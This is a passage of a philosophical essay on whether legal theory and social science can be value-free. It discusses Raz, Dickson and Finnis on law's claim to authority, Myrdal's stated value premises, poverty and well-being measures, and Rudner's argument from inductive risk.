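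Raz also identifies what he calls detached statements, in which a speaker says what follows from the point of view of a legal system without endorsing it or reporting anyone's beliefs. A lawyer who tells a tenant "You have a duty to leave by Friday" need not think that the tenant really ought to leave. She isn't reporting what others believe either, since perhaps nobody else has thought about this tenant's case. This explains how Weber's anarchist could teach law, and how a theorist can use words like "duty" throughout a book without accepting that anyone has the duties he describes.

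### What makes law's claim to authority important

Raz and Dickson both think it is important that law claims authority over its subjects. A theorist could say that the claim is important because it does good, as Finnis might, but this would be a direct evaluation. Dickson thinks the claim can be judged important on other grounds, and a set of lecture slides, *Indirectly and Directly Evaluative Legal Theory*, lists them.

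The fact that every legal system makes the claim isn't enough to show that the claim is important. Every legal system also depends on officials who need sleep, and no legal theorist dwells on that. A theorist also has to decide what counts as a legal system before she can check what legal systems have in common. If she leaves out a gang that collects protection money because it claims no right to the money, she has already assumed that the claim matters.

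The theorist might say instead that people who live under law consider the claim important. A tenant who receives an eviction order may ask whether the court had the right to issue it, though she wouldn't ask whether a burglar had the right to rob her. Reporting this fact about tenants requires no moral judgment. But if the landlord and the bailiff don't care about the court's right, the theorist has to decide whose view to follow. Finnis would follow the people whose view is most reasonable, but the theorist could instead follow those whose beliefs keep the system going. If judges stopped believing that their rulings bound anyone, the courts might collapse, whereas if a few tenants stopped believing it, the bailiffs would carry on. The judges' belief is therefore important even if it is false.

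Dickson's best argument is that officials who claim authority will apply the law to people, and may use force against them, whether or not they are justified in doing so. A bailiff and a gang can both throw a family out of its home, but the bailiff's claim to be acting by right helps explain why the police assist him, why the neighbours stand aside, and why the family goes to a judge instead of fighting back. People can accept this explanation whether they admire the court or hate it.

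A critic can still ask why the theorist explains these things rather than how many times bailiffs knock. The obvious answer is that losing a home matters. The theorist can report that people care about losing their homes, or she can claim herself that it is bad for them. The second is a value judgment about homelessness, but it doesn't settle whether the court's authority is good.

Moral judgment is harder to avoid if law's claim to authority is important because it bears on whether law is justified. Hart gave a reason of this kind in an interview that Dickson quotes, saying that theorists pick out features relevant to the moral questions people ask about law. To know which features are relevant, the theorist needs some idea of what could justify a legal system. Suppose one reader thinks that housing laws should be judged only by how many people they house. He may regard the law's claim to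 authority as a side issue. Another thinks that nobody may give orders to other adults without a special right to do so, and she will want to know about that claim first. If the theorist sides with her, he makes a moral judgment about how institutions ought to treat people. He could avoid this by reporting that many people share her opinion, but then he would be relying on their beliefs rather than on what is morally relevant.

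A theorist can explain why law's claim to authority matters without deciding whether law is good. Dickson's distinction between direct and indirect evaluation is enough to resist Finnis's conclusion that the theorist has to endorse law's purpose. But whether he can avoid every moral judgment depends on the reason he gives for the claim's importance, because "indirectly evaluative" covers both moral and non-moral reasons.

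### Whether only good reasons count

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnis replies to Raz and Dickson with a question: once theorists begin to deal in reasons, "can anything other than good reasons count?" He regards moral reasoning as simply practical reasoning that is fully critical and omits nothing relevant. In his view, a theorist who asks what reasons people have for making law but refuses to consider moral reasons has stopped partway.

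The question conflates the theorist's reasons for including a feature with people's reasons for having law. The theorist does need good reasons, but one good reason can be that the feature explains what people do. A doctor can rightly call it important that a virus spreads before symptoms appear, without approving of the virus.

Finnis would point out that law differs from viruses because people make it for reasons, but people also commit fraud for reasons. Nobody could explain a pyramid scheme without mentioning the returns its organisers promise, because the promise gives people an apparent reason to invest. A historian needs to understand why high returns would be attractive, but she doesn't have to believe that investors will receive them. Similarly, Raz makes law's claim to authority central to his theory even though he thinks the claim is often unjustified.

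Finnis's argument is stronger when theorists have to choose between rival concepts of law. In his 2007 lecture, he quotes a 1983 passage in which Hart admits that some disputes in legal philosophy arise because people's concepts reflect different values. Hart says that neutral analysis of language can't resolve these disputes and that they require "reasoned argument directed to understanding the merits of conflicting theories". Finnis grants that Hart may not have had the concept of law itself in mind. *Descriptive Jurisprudence*, an essay on Hart's method, likewise argues that Hart's descriptivism was not consistent, although he defended it in the *Postscript*.

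Hart and Raz, for example, disagree about what is central to law. Both think that law claims priority over other standards. But Raz says that law claims to impose moral duties, while Hart thinks that people can accept legal obligations for reasons unrelated to morality. Hart called it an "unbalanced perspective" to put moral obligation at the centre of law, and thought this no more plausible than Marxist theories that put class conflict there. Evidence about how judges speak and what they believe might settle part of the disagreement. If Hart and Raz agreed on all such evidence and still disagreed about what was central, they would have to say what they wanted a theory of law to achieve. Finnis would want them to defend that aim morally. They could also defend it by showing what it helps people explain, and accept that a theorist with different questions may prefer another concept.

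### Moral reasons for a neutral method

Theorists may also have moral reasons for keeping moral judgment out of their theories. Dickson recommends an "attitude of due wariness" towards law, so that people can understand it without venerating it and then assess it accurately. Hart responded to Dworkin's approach of showing law in its best light by asking, "Why not show it in the worst light?" Liam Murphy (2001), in *The Political Question of the Concept of Law*, thinks Hart refused to show law in its best light partly for political reasons.

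Dickson can think that excessive respect for law is dangerous, and for that reason take care to describe it accurately. This motive does not make the resulting theory a moral one.

Murphy's own argument goes further. As Dickson explains it, he thinks people should adopt a concept on which social facts alone determine what the law is, because otherwise they may assume too readily that whatever is law must be just. Dickson and Raz, among others, regard this type of argument as wishful thinking, since a belief can have good effects and still be false. Murphy answers that for some features of law there is no fact for the theorist to ignore. That is a fair answer if the issue is which definition to adopt, but then the theorist is recommending a concept of law and should say so. Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, likewise thinks that theorists may recommend a concept because of its effects,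 and that describing the concept a society already has is a separate task.

### The dispute since Dickson's book

Positivists continue to defend moral neutrality. Marmor (2005), in *Legal Positivism*, for example, rejects the increasingly popular claim that positivism is really a normative theory. *Why Legal Theory Is Political Philosophy* uses Dickson's own distinctions to argue against neutrality, claiming that a theory of law has to take sides on some contested political questions. It also argues that theorists who say legal institutions have a moral aim weaken their positivism about legal norms. This is a problem for positivists who give law such an aim, but Hart expressly declined to do so. Kyritsis, in *Is moralized jurisprudence redundant*, makes a narrower objection. He doubts that indirect evaluation has to come before moral evaluation, though he does not claim that it is unsound.

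Pojanowski (2021) thinks that Dickson has three aims that don't fit together: to find the essential features of law everywhere, to base them on how participants understand law, and to remain morally neutral. Theorists who follow the model of natural science can look for universal features without making moral judgments, but many of them pay little attention to what participants think they are doing. A theorist who starts from people's own understanding of law will find that it differs between societies, and will need some way to choose among these understandings. Pojanowski gives up neutrality and sides with the natural law tradition. A theorist could instead give up the search for essential features, as Leiter recommends, and describe what people in different societies treat as law. Raz moved some way towards this late in his career, when he denied assuming that his society had a single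 concept of law.

Dickson restated her position in *Elucidating Law* (2022), which treats legal philosophy as an inquiry in stages, where theorists explain what law is before they assess it morally. According to Choice's *Review Of "Elucidating Law" By J. Dickson* (2023), she still holds that law has an essential nature, but she gives no fixed list of questions because law is complex and judgments of significance change. This makes her position easier to defend against Finnis. If a feature can be important for answering one question and not another, a theorist doesn't need a moral standard to rank all of law's features. But two theorists with different questions may then produce different accounts of law, and neither could claim that theirs is the only correct one.

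Some researchers now run psychological studies of what ordinary people count as law, instead of relying on what philosophers suppose "we" would say. Such a study could find out whether tenants and judges think law's claim to authority is important. If the two groups disagreed, the theorist would have to report both answers or justify preferring one.

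## Myrdal's case for stating value premises openly

In *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States, Myrdal (1944) argues that social scientists should state their values as assumptions and show which conclusions depend on them. He calls the usual practice of trying to avoid bias by keeping value judgments out of the work "a hopeless and misdirected venture". In an appendix on method, he argues that researchers who attempt this go on making value judgments but stop noticing them.

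Myrdal came to the subject of American race relations as an outsider. According to *Gunnar Myrdal's An American Dilemma (1944) as a Swedish Text*, the Carnegie Corporation of New York commissioned the study and never considered an American to direct it. In his preface, Myrdal says he had hardly thought about the subject before, and he suspects that this made him more aware of how often value judgments enter the discussion.

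Myrdal calls the value judgments people hold "valuations". They lead a researcher to ask some questions and not others, which he thinks is harmless if she knows it is happening. Bias arises, in his view, when a valuation she has not stated, and may not have noticed, affects what she observes and infers: "it is the hidden valuations which give entrance to biases".

He therefore rejects two common precautions, sticking to the facts and avoiding practical conclusions. He argues that nobody can collect facts without a hypothesis, and that researchers who say as little as possible about their theories leave more room for bias, because nobody discusses their assumptions. Many leading American social scientists took pride in avoiding practical conclusions, which Myrdal explains partly as a reaction against an earlier generation of reformers, many of them clergymen. But leaving out the recommendations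 does not remove valuations that affected the planning of the study. Softening a few phrases does not help either, nor does adding something favourable about a region after criticising it. Myrdal regards this habit of understatement as itself a bias.

### How valuations hide

Some technical terms contain hidden valuations. A ball at rest in a bowl is in equilibrium, and nobody thinks this is good or bad. But Myrdal thinks that when a sociologist says two races have reached an equilibrium, readers will almost inevitably infer that things are as they should be. "Balance", "harmony" and "adjustment" have the same effect, while "maladjustment" and "disorganization" suggest that something has gone wrong. Myrdal makes a similar complaint about "function", because an institution can have a function only in relation to some purpose. A writer who doesn't name the purpose can make the institution sound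 worth keeping without saying who benefits from it.

Myrdal's best example comes from Bertram Doyle, a Black sociologist who published a book on racial etiquette in the South in 1937. Discussing how education had affected the former slaves, Doyle wrote that it was a liability if it caused disorganization, but an asset if it provided an outlet for feelings that might otherwise have gone into politics and caused discord. A reader who thinks that former slaves should have taken part in politics would count the second effect as a loss. Doyle doesn't say why he thinks otherwise, so his value judgment looks like part of the evidence.

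Myrdal does not claim that such terms always mislead, and he grants that economists have learned a great deal by using "equilibrium" purely as a tool. He is harder on "accommodation", the sociologist Robert Park's term for the adjustments people make to situations created by conflict. Colleagues told him that the word implies only that cooperation and social order are good, which they considered self-evident. He answered that they should then say so openly, and that it isn't self-evident to a group that might get better terms by continuing the conflict. The word also covers almost any state of race relations short of a riot, so a writer who approves of accommodation in general ends up approving of whatever arrangement exists.

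This is a good argument against anyone who treats accommodation as good, but Park could say that he didn't. In a passage Myrdal quotes, Park lists slavery among society's accommodations, along with property and the family. He may have meant only that slavery was once a settled arrangement, which is true. Myrdal thinks Park probably had no conservative intentions, and mainly objects that Park ignored the possibility of deliberate change.

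Appeals to the good of "society" can also conceal valuations. Myrdal says that even in statistical studies, researchers call things desirable for society without explaining how they reached that judgment. "Desirable for society" is clear enough if everyone's interests coincide, as Enlightenment philosophers believed they could. The radicals among them thought this would happen only after society had reformed its institutions, especially property. The conservatives assumed it was already true, and Myrdal thinks social scientists inherited the assumption from them. Myrdal finds something close to common interests only in a crisis, such as a war that everybody wants to win. In ordinary times, a rent freeze may help tenants at landlords' expense. An economist who says it benefits society has weighed one group's interests against another's without saying how.

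Scholarly convention is harder to notice, because everyone in a field may share it. Myrdal asks whether a researcher should compare Black and white Americans directly or allow for Black workers being concentrated in the worst-paid occupations. If employers keep Black workers out of the better jobs, comparing wages within each occupation will miss part of the harm. A researcher whose discipline always makes one of these comparisons may not realise that she has chosen it.

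### Why Myrdal wanted the premises in the open

The Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that law can do little to change customs. After the Civil War, he wrote, legislators had tried in vain to control relations between the races in the South, and people could no more interfere than spectators at a volcanic eruption. Myrdal has doubts about Sumner's theory, but he points out that Sumner's advice against interfering does not follow from it. Someone who wants to change a custom can accept that it will resist change and decide to start where people already doubt it. She would also look for different facts from Sumner, who usually emphasised how little customs change. She would want to know about exceptions and about people with a divided conscience.

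Sumner argued from what is to what people ought to do, and the is–ought gap means he needed a value premise to do so. Myrdal says every practical conclusion needs one. If the author doesn't state the premise, readers can't tell how far to trust the conclusion, and they may think the facts alone support it.

Myrdal argues that any practical conclusion a social scientist draws will rest on some value, so she bears responsibility for telling the public what to aim at whether or not she states that value. She might object that stating it gives her too much responsibility, but he thinks it leaves her with less, because it draws readers' attention to the premise and helps them criticise it. He adds that the research itself depends on the premises mainly for its viewpoint and direction, and that stating them is a precaution against bias.

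Myrdal is right that a researcher is no less responsible when she leaves her value premises unstated. He also claims that stating them reduces her responsibility, but that depends on who reads the study. A critic who disagrees with the premises can discard the recommendations and keep the data. A minister who reads only a summary of the recommendations can't do this, so the researcher is as responsible for his decision as if she hadn't stated her premises.

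Myrdal also expects research to become less emotional when researchers state their value premises openly. He compares planning social change with planning a bridge, and says that emotion has the most influence when researchers suppress their valuations or conceal them in what they call facts. This is plausible for a researcher who might otherwise argue for her values by exaggerating her evidence. But someone who has publicly committed herself to a cause may also become more reluctant to report facts that count against it, and Myrdal offers no evidence about which effect is stronger.

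### How to choose and use a value premise

Myrdal divides research into two stages. In theoretical research, the social scientist establishes facts and causes. In practical research, she combines these with value premises to work out policies. The causes and effects she described in the first stage then become means and ends.

A sociologist who studied evictions in this way would have to find out what people in the town value. She can't derive her premises from the data, since facts alone don't establish what is good, but she shouldn't choose them arbitrarily. Myrdal tells her to use values that people actually hold, and to concentrate on those of large groups or small, powerful ones. She might find that most tenants think nobody should lose a home without a court hearing, while most landlords think owners may decide who lives in their property. If her evidence shows that an aim is impossible,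 she should explain why rather than adopt it. She also has to remove contradictions within each set of premises.

The value premises must be specific enough to apply to cases. "Evictions should be fair" is too vague, but with "no eviction without a hearing", a researcher can define a wrongful eviction as one without a hearing and count such evictions. Because she has stated the value behind "wrongful", even a landlord who rejects that value can check her count. She could invent a neutral term instead, but Myrdal thinks this would be pointless. If people care about what the new term covers, it will soon sound as critical as the old one.

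The researcher then works out a policy for each set of premises. Suppose that half the evicted families had no hearing, and that a new court could hear every case. The tenants' premise would support the court, and the landlords' premise would count against it. Myrdal says that no premise is self-evident or generally valid, so the researcher can recommend each policy only to people who accept the premise behind it. Her conclusions are like Raz's detached statements, because she says what follows from a point of view without endorsing it.

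### The American Creed as a premise

In his own study, Myrdal mostly used a single set of premises. He says that no one had the resources to work through every important set of values, so he chose one for a preliminary analysis and hoped to introduce others later. He called this set the American Creed, meaning the ideals of liberty, equality and fair opportunity that Americans profess. He explains that he calls it American only because Americans adhere to it, and that it is much the same as the creed of other democracies.

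Most of Myrdal's reasons for choosing the Creed are claims about Americans. He says that no other set of ideals had as much authority over people's minds, and that the country's history showed Americans gradually putting it into practice. He also thinks the Creed helps explain why the average American regarded race as a problem at all, since the treatment of Black people plainly conflicted with those ideals. The Creed was also precise enough to use, since, as he notes, most of the premises he needed had long been part of the Constitution and state laws.

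Research on voting shows how the premise works. If citizens should have an equal right to vote, a researcher will want to explain why so many Black citizens can't. Myrdal observes that scholars had already organised their work around this question without stating the premise behind it. He says the term "discrimination" also comes from the Creed. A believer in racial hierarchy could observe the same exclusion from voting and consider it proper.

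Myrdal concludes that, judged by the Creed, the position of Black Americans is "a century-long lag of public morals". Elsewhere he lists "cultural lag" among the terms that conceal a valuation, because it implies that people ought to catch up. His own use of "lag" follows his rule of stating value premises openly, since he names the standard the country has fallen behind. He also prints his premises in italics throughout the book as a warning to his readers and himself.

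Myrdal is less careful in the preface. He calls the Creed's ideals "high" and says that a study of the subject must record "nearly everything which is bad and wrong in America". A researcher who was only assuming the Creed would have written "bad by the standards that Americans profess". Myrdal evidently believed in equality himself. Angresano (1986), in *Gunnar Myrdal as a Social Economist*, says that Myrdal's value premises came from the Enlightenment ideals he had adopted, and Lyon (1997), in *Speaking Volumes*, remembers the book as conveying Myrdal's social democratic outlook. His personal beliefs do not affect whether he was right about what the Creed requires, but they raise a question about why he chose it.

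### Whether choosing the premise is itself a value judgment

Many white Southerners in 1944 believed in segregation and had the power to enforce it, so their belief also qualified as a value premise under Myrdal's rules. His rules narrow the choice of values, but the researcher still has to decide which ones to use.

Myrdal could say that the Creed had a better claim because even segregationists professed it. That is a factual claim, but his evidence for it was thin. He admits that there were few studies of public opinion about race and that he had relied mostly on "impressionistic observations". Even a perfect survey would not have settled which ideals to use. A researcher could choose the ideals with the most authority or those of the people who suffer most under present arrangements, and choosing between them requires a view about what research ought to do.

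The Creed's ideals also conflict with each other. Myrdal says that in economic matters some Americans appealed to it for equality of opportunity and others for the liberty to run a business as they pleased. An employer who refuses to hire Black workers violates the first ideal but can defend himself by appealing to the second. Myrdal observes that opinion was moving towards equality of opportunity. This is a fact about Americans, and a researcher who gives equality priority because of it has assumed that she should follow the trend.

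Myrdal accepts much of this objection. He says that his choice of the Creed determined the whole direction of his research and made it one-sided. He denies that it was a bias, because he chose it consciously and told his readers. This is a fair defence of his results, just as a study of poverty can be accurate under one definition when others were available.

But the choice also influenced what the book was about. In *An American Dilemma a Review*, reproduced by Teaching American History, the novelist Ralph Ellison says that Myrdal located the problem in the heart of the white American. Ellison considered this analysis the book's main virtue but also saw a danger in it. One danger is that a study of how white people fail to live up to their ideals may include less about what Black people want.

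Myrdal's full procedure would have answered the objection better than his book did. He wanted researchers to repeat the practical analysis with other sets of premises, but said he had time and space to do this at only a few points. If he had worked out what a segregationist should conclude from the same data on wages and voting, readers could have seen which of his proposals depended on the Creed.

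### Values that a declaration leaves out

A researcher can declare only the values she knows she has. Nagel called open declaration close to a counsel of perfection for this reason, and Myrdal concedes that convention often rests on preconceptions nobody knows about. He also says that social scientists never entirely free themselves from the biases of their culture. So when he calls explicit premises the only device for excluding bias, he can't mean that they exclude all of it.

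Myrdal mentions other remedies, such as continual criticism by colleagues and ideas from other sciences and from outside science. These may well uncover assumptions that the author has missed, but they would work just as well on a study with no declared premises. The same is true of choosing a foreign director. Myrdal could notice things that Americans took for granted, but he also brought assumptions from Sweden. He had great confidence in "social engineering", by which he meant planning social change on scientific advice. He discusses it openly, but as a matter of method rather than as a value premise, so a reader who shares the Creed and distrusts planners would get no warning from the italicized premises.

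A declared value may also be too general to help. Someone who says she believes in equal opportunity hasn't told her readers whether she compared all workers or only those in the same occupation. Myrdal sees this and says that a full statement of a research problem includes its scope, its hypothesis and the definitions of all its terms. These details probably help readers more than the statement of ideals, since they show where a different choice could have changed the result. A general declaration might even make readers less alert, if they assume the author has told them everything. Experiments can test whether disclosure has this effect.

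### Declaring a value and examining it

Suppose a researcher states as her premise that white people should govern and Black people should obey. She shows that many people in the region agree, defines her terms accordingly, and works out which laws would keep Black people from power. She has followed Myrdal's procedure, and her readers know what she assumed, but she has given them no reason to accept it.

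A researcher declares a value by telling readers that a conclusion depends on it, and examines it by asking whether it is sound. She has to identify a value before she can examine it, but she can declare one without examining it.

Myrdal had a philosophical reason for asking researchers only to declare their values, not to justify them. Caldas and Neves, in *The meaning of objectivity*, quote his 1930 statement that there are no values in the objective sense, "only subjective valuations". He took this view from the Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström. According to Barbaroux and Bellet (2014), in *Monetary Policy and Value Judgments*, Hägerström held the non-cognitivist view that moral judgments only express emotion. He thought scholars could find out what people value but couldn't infer from this what is valuable. Myrdal's 1944 rule that no premise is generally valid fits this theory. If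 the theory is right, a researcher can state her ultimate values but can't show that they are correct.

Barbaroux and Bellet think that Myrdal had trouble reconciling this scepticism with giving policy advice. Conditional advice avoids the difficulty, because "If you want Black citizens to vote, abolish the poll tax" can be true even if no value judgment is. But a sceptic who says without qualification that segregation is wrong has to admit that he is only expressing a feeling, and Myrdal's preface reads as though he meant more than that.

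Myrdal does recommend examining values to some extent. People's valuations depend partly on their beliefs, and he wants researchers to ask what people would value if they knew the facts. A white taxpayer may oppose spending on Black schools because he thinks Black children can't learn. If he discovered that they can, he might change his mind. Researchers can also show that someone's values contradict each other or that his aims are impossible. These tests are useful in the study of race, where so many people have defended their attitudes with false beliefs.

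But a man who has his facts right and consistently prefers racial hierarchy would pass all of these tests. Myrdal could point out that the American Creed condemns him. If the man professes the Creed, he contradicts himself, but he can escape the contradiction by giving up the Creed, and Myrdal would then have no further argument. Finnis would say that the man is mistaken about what is good for people, and would try to show why. Finnis asks legal theorists to make this kind of evaluation openly.

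The difference affects what Myrdal can mean when he says that stating premises openly helps readers criticise them. A reader can object that few people hold the premise, or that it is vague, unworkable or based on a factual mistake. If she objects that it is unjust, however, she can't expect a sceptic to treat this as more than a report of her feelings. Finnis's approach allows that objection, but it requires the theorist to defend value judgments on which, as Hammersley says, social scientists have no special authority.

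### How far Myrdal departs from Weber

Myrdal's procedure is compatible with most of what Weber said. Weber also thought scholars could argue openly for their ideals and test whether an aim was achievable and consistent. Both men held that facts alone don't yield practical conclusions and that values determine which facts are worth studying. Berg (2025), in *The Value Premises of Social Scientists Must Be Clarified*, names Weber as an influence on Myrdal.

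Myrdal's remark that a disinterested social science is "pure nonsense" applies better to the American social scientists who refused to draw any practical conclusions than to Weber, whom it seems to attack. Weber never asked scholars to be disinterested, and the Americans' rule was stricter than his.

Weber and Myrdal disagree about loaded words. Weber advised his colleagues to stop using "adapted", whereas Myrdal would let them keep such a word if they defined it by a stated value. Myrdal's advice is better when any substitute would soon acquire the same associations, but Weber's is safer when the writer can't say exactly what standard she is using.

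Weber and Myrdal disagree more seriously about who should draw practical conclusions. Weber worried that professors would use their academic authority to promote their politics. Myrdal thought that social scientists understood the facts better than politicians or ordinary citizens did, and were therefore best placed to organise them for practical purposes. He added that governments have to act every day and can't wait for complete knowledge. Both concerns are reasonable. A government needs advice, but officials who receive a finished plan from experts may forget that it depends on a value premise they did not choose.

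Myrdal later moved further from Weber, at least in how he described his position. In 1930 he believed, much as Robbins did, that economists could remove the political element from their theories and be left with a value-free science. By 1969 he called this "naïve empiricism" and said that valuations are already involved when researchers observe facts. His colleague Lundberg complained in 1974 that the clear argument of the 1930 book had given way to "rather muddled thoughts".

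Myrdal argued that researchers need questions before they can observe anything, and that questions express an interest in the world. Weber had said much the same in 1904 without concluding that values decide the answer. Lundberg would be right if Myrdal had meant that a researcher's values determine what she finds, but that was not his argument. A segregationist who used Myrdal's definitions to count the registered Black voters in a Mississippi county should get the same number as Myrdal.

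## Whether choosing measures and weighing evidence requires value judgments

People who use the same definition should get the same count, whatever their politics. But researchers have to choose the definition and decide when there is enough evidence to announce a result. Critics of the value-free ideal argue that they can't do either without value judgments, even if they avoid words like "cruel".

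### Two poverty lines

Suppose a village has ten households, with yearly incomes of 8, 10, 11, 15, 19, 21, 25, 30, 40 and 60 thousand pounds. The median income is 20 thousand. A sociologist who counts a household as poor if it has less than 60 per cent of the median draws the line at 12 thousand and finds that 30 per cent are poor. An economist who uses a fixed line of 9 thousand, his estimate of what a year's food and shelter cost, finds that 10 per cent are poor.

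The two rates respond differently when incomes change and prices don't:

| Change in incomes | Below 60% of the median | Below 9 thousand |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 10% |
| Every income doubles | 30% | 0% |
| Every income halves | 30% | 40% |
| The households on 19 and 21 thousand each gain 8 thousand | 40% | 10% |
| The poorest household gains 5 thousand | 20% | 0% |

As in Hammersley's example, doubling every income ends poverty by one definition and leaves it unchanged by the other. If every income halves, three more households can't pay for food and shelter, but the sociologist's rate stays the same. If the two households in the middle get a raise, the median rises to 26 thousand and the household on 15 thousand is now just below her line, so her rate goes up even though nobody has less money than before.

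The sociologist and the economist agree about every household's income, and each can confirm the other's figures. Their choice of line is therefore partly like a choice between miles and kilometres, as a defender of value-free social science might say. But anyone can turn miles into kilometres by multiplying, while no formula turns the sociologist's 30 per cent into the economist's 10 per cent. If the three poorest households had 10, 10 and 11 thousand, the sociologist's rate would still be 30 per cent, but the economist's would be zero. Readers can convert one rate into the other only if the researcher publishes the incomes as well as the line she used.

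A researcher can state a poverty line without making a value judgment, but may need to make one to choose the line. The sociologist might prefer the relative line because other countries use it and she wants to compare results. Or she might think that people who can't afford what their neighbours take for granted suffer an injustice, which is a moral judgment.

Researchers who agree on a poverty line still have to choose how to measure poverty. Suppose the poorest household loses 1 thousand pounds to the household on 11 thousand, which raises that household to 12 thousand and means it is no longer below the sociologist's line. The poverty rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, although the poorest household has become poorer. A researcher who thinks this is no improvement could measure how far people fall below the line instead of counting them.

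The economist Wilfred Beckerman concludes from choices like these that even descriptive economics can't be value-free. One of his examples is inequality, which economists can also define in several ways. Peters (2020) quotes this argument in *Values in science* and objects that it assumes defining terms is part of science. If defining terms is a preparation for science, the research that follows could still be value-free. Peters adds that deciding what to call science is itself a value judgment. Peters has found a gap in Beckerman's argument, but moving the definition outside science doesn't help a councillor who reads only the headline figure.

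### Mixed claims about well-being

A poverty line at least refers to money, which researchers can count. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova considers research on whether people's lives are going well. She calls an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment.

The claim "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is partly empirical and partly evaluative. It is empirical because researchers could find that commuters are doing as well as everyone else. If commuters are doing worse, researchers need further evidence to show that commuting is the cause, since these people may have been unhappy before they started commuting. But researchers can't test the claim at all without some idea of what it is for a life to go well. This is usually a judgment about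 what is good for the person living that life, so it is a value judgment but not a moral one.

Psychologists work with three main definitions of well-being. Some define it as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, and ask people how they feel at different moments. Others define it as satisfaction with one's life as a whole. A third group defines it as flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. Alexandrova points out that each definition rules out some findings in advance. For example, a researcher who relies on life satisfaction can never find that a habitual complainer's life is going well, nor can one who measures only emotions find that a tormented artist is living well.

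The choice can also change the answer to a policy question. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. If they are right, "Higher incomes make people better off" may be true under one definition of "better off" and false under another, as with "Poverty has ended" in the village.

Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising suggests a remedy. A researcher can write, "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes are associated with lower well-being," and leave others to decide whether well-being is life satisfaction. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the definition that follows "if". People within a community disagree about the definition, so researchers can't simply use the one their community accepts. There are also too many definitions to try them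 all, since well-being could even be defined as knowledge of God or a meditative state.

Researchers could also leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians. Alexandrova objects that questions of value keep coming up during the research. Someone who studies divorce only as a loss will look for shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while someone who thinks it can also be an opportunity will follow people for years. She adds that researchers learn about values from their work. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew how institutions harmed orphans.

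Peters answers each point. Researchers could report how many people in the community accept each definition, or choose a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers or politicians who did their job properly would ask the psychologists what they had learned.

Peters is right that a conditional claim about commuting is value-free no matter how the researcher chose the condition, because anyone can test it. But if value judgments come up throughout a study, the condition has to mention all of them and may become too long to use.

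The orphan research is also weaker evidence than Alexandrova suggests. The psychologists discovered what institutions do to children, but almost everyone would already have counted those effects as harm. Her argument is stronger when she cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says facts can support value judgments without entailing them, just as data can with theories. This is compatible with the is–ought gap, which concerns only entailment.

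Other philosophers and social scientists divide the work differently. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes one group that wants to build measures on philosophers' theories and another that wants to start from direct measures of well-being and study what affects them. Alexandrova belongs to a third group, which wants researchers to adjust the theories and the measures to each other.

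### Alexandrova's three rules

Alexandrova thinks science should keep mixed claims but guard against two dangers. The first, which she calls imposition, happens when researchers use an idea of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Some economists, for example, have proposed measuring a nation's well-being by the balance of its citizens' emotions, and a citizen might object that justice or mutual trust matters too. The second danger is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. For example, an economist at the British Treasury once told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means".

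To deal with these dangers, Alexandrova proposes three rules:

1. Find the value judgments in the methods and measures, and state them.
2. Check whether the result stays the same when people disagree about those values.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned before choosing a measure.

Myrdal's rule is that researchers should state their values, but this can be hard to follow. Some researchers measure children's well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and similar statistics. They treat these statistics as indicators of well-being rather than well-being itself, and they usually don't say what well-being is. Alexandrova regards this omission as a failure of objectivity.

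Her second rule is the most useful of the three, because it can make the disagreement irrelevant. In the village, a grant of £5,000 to the poorest household reduces poverty by both lines, so a council can accept that result without deciding what poverty is. It would have to decide that before it could say whether the doubling of incomes reduced poverty.

Alexandrova bases her model for consultation on an inquiry by the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. The office settled on a mixture that included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education. For harder cases, she recommends small discussion groups of researchers, officials, scholars who favour different theories, and a representative sample of the people affected. She admits that this would be expensive and might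 not work.

Consultation makes it less likely that experts will impose their values unnoticed, but it doesn't always produce a decision. According to Alexandrova, the statistics office settled the experts' disagreements partly by including as many items as was practical. If life expectancy rises while happiness falls, a minister who wants to know whether the country is doing better still has to decide which matters more. Consultation also can't show that a measure is correct, since the public may overlook something too. Alexandrova claims only that consultation gives people a reason to trust the choice.

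### Rudner's argument from the cost of mistakes

Even after the sociologist has settled her definitions and found a way to test whether free legal advice prevents evictions, she has to decide how much evidence is enough. The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision requires a moral judgment.

Rudner looked for a value judgment within the research itself. He thought the arguments that scientists choose problems because of their values, and that scientists are only human, were too weak because defenders of the value-free ideal had ready answers to them.

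Rudner's argument starts from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before they exploded the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

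Statisticians face the same decision when they choose a significance level. When there is no effect, a test at the 5 per cent level will still report one about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about this figure, which had become standard without any rigorous justification.

Philosophers call the problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, with the costs of each error. Rudner gives no formula, but a simple one follows from the ordinary theory of rational choice. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, C1 the cost of wrongly accepting it, and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of accepting the hypothesis is (1 − *p*) × C1, because accepting it does harm only if it is false. The expected cost of rejecting it is *p* × C2.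 Accepting it is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2, or equivalently *p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

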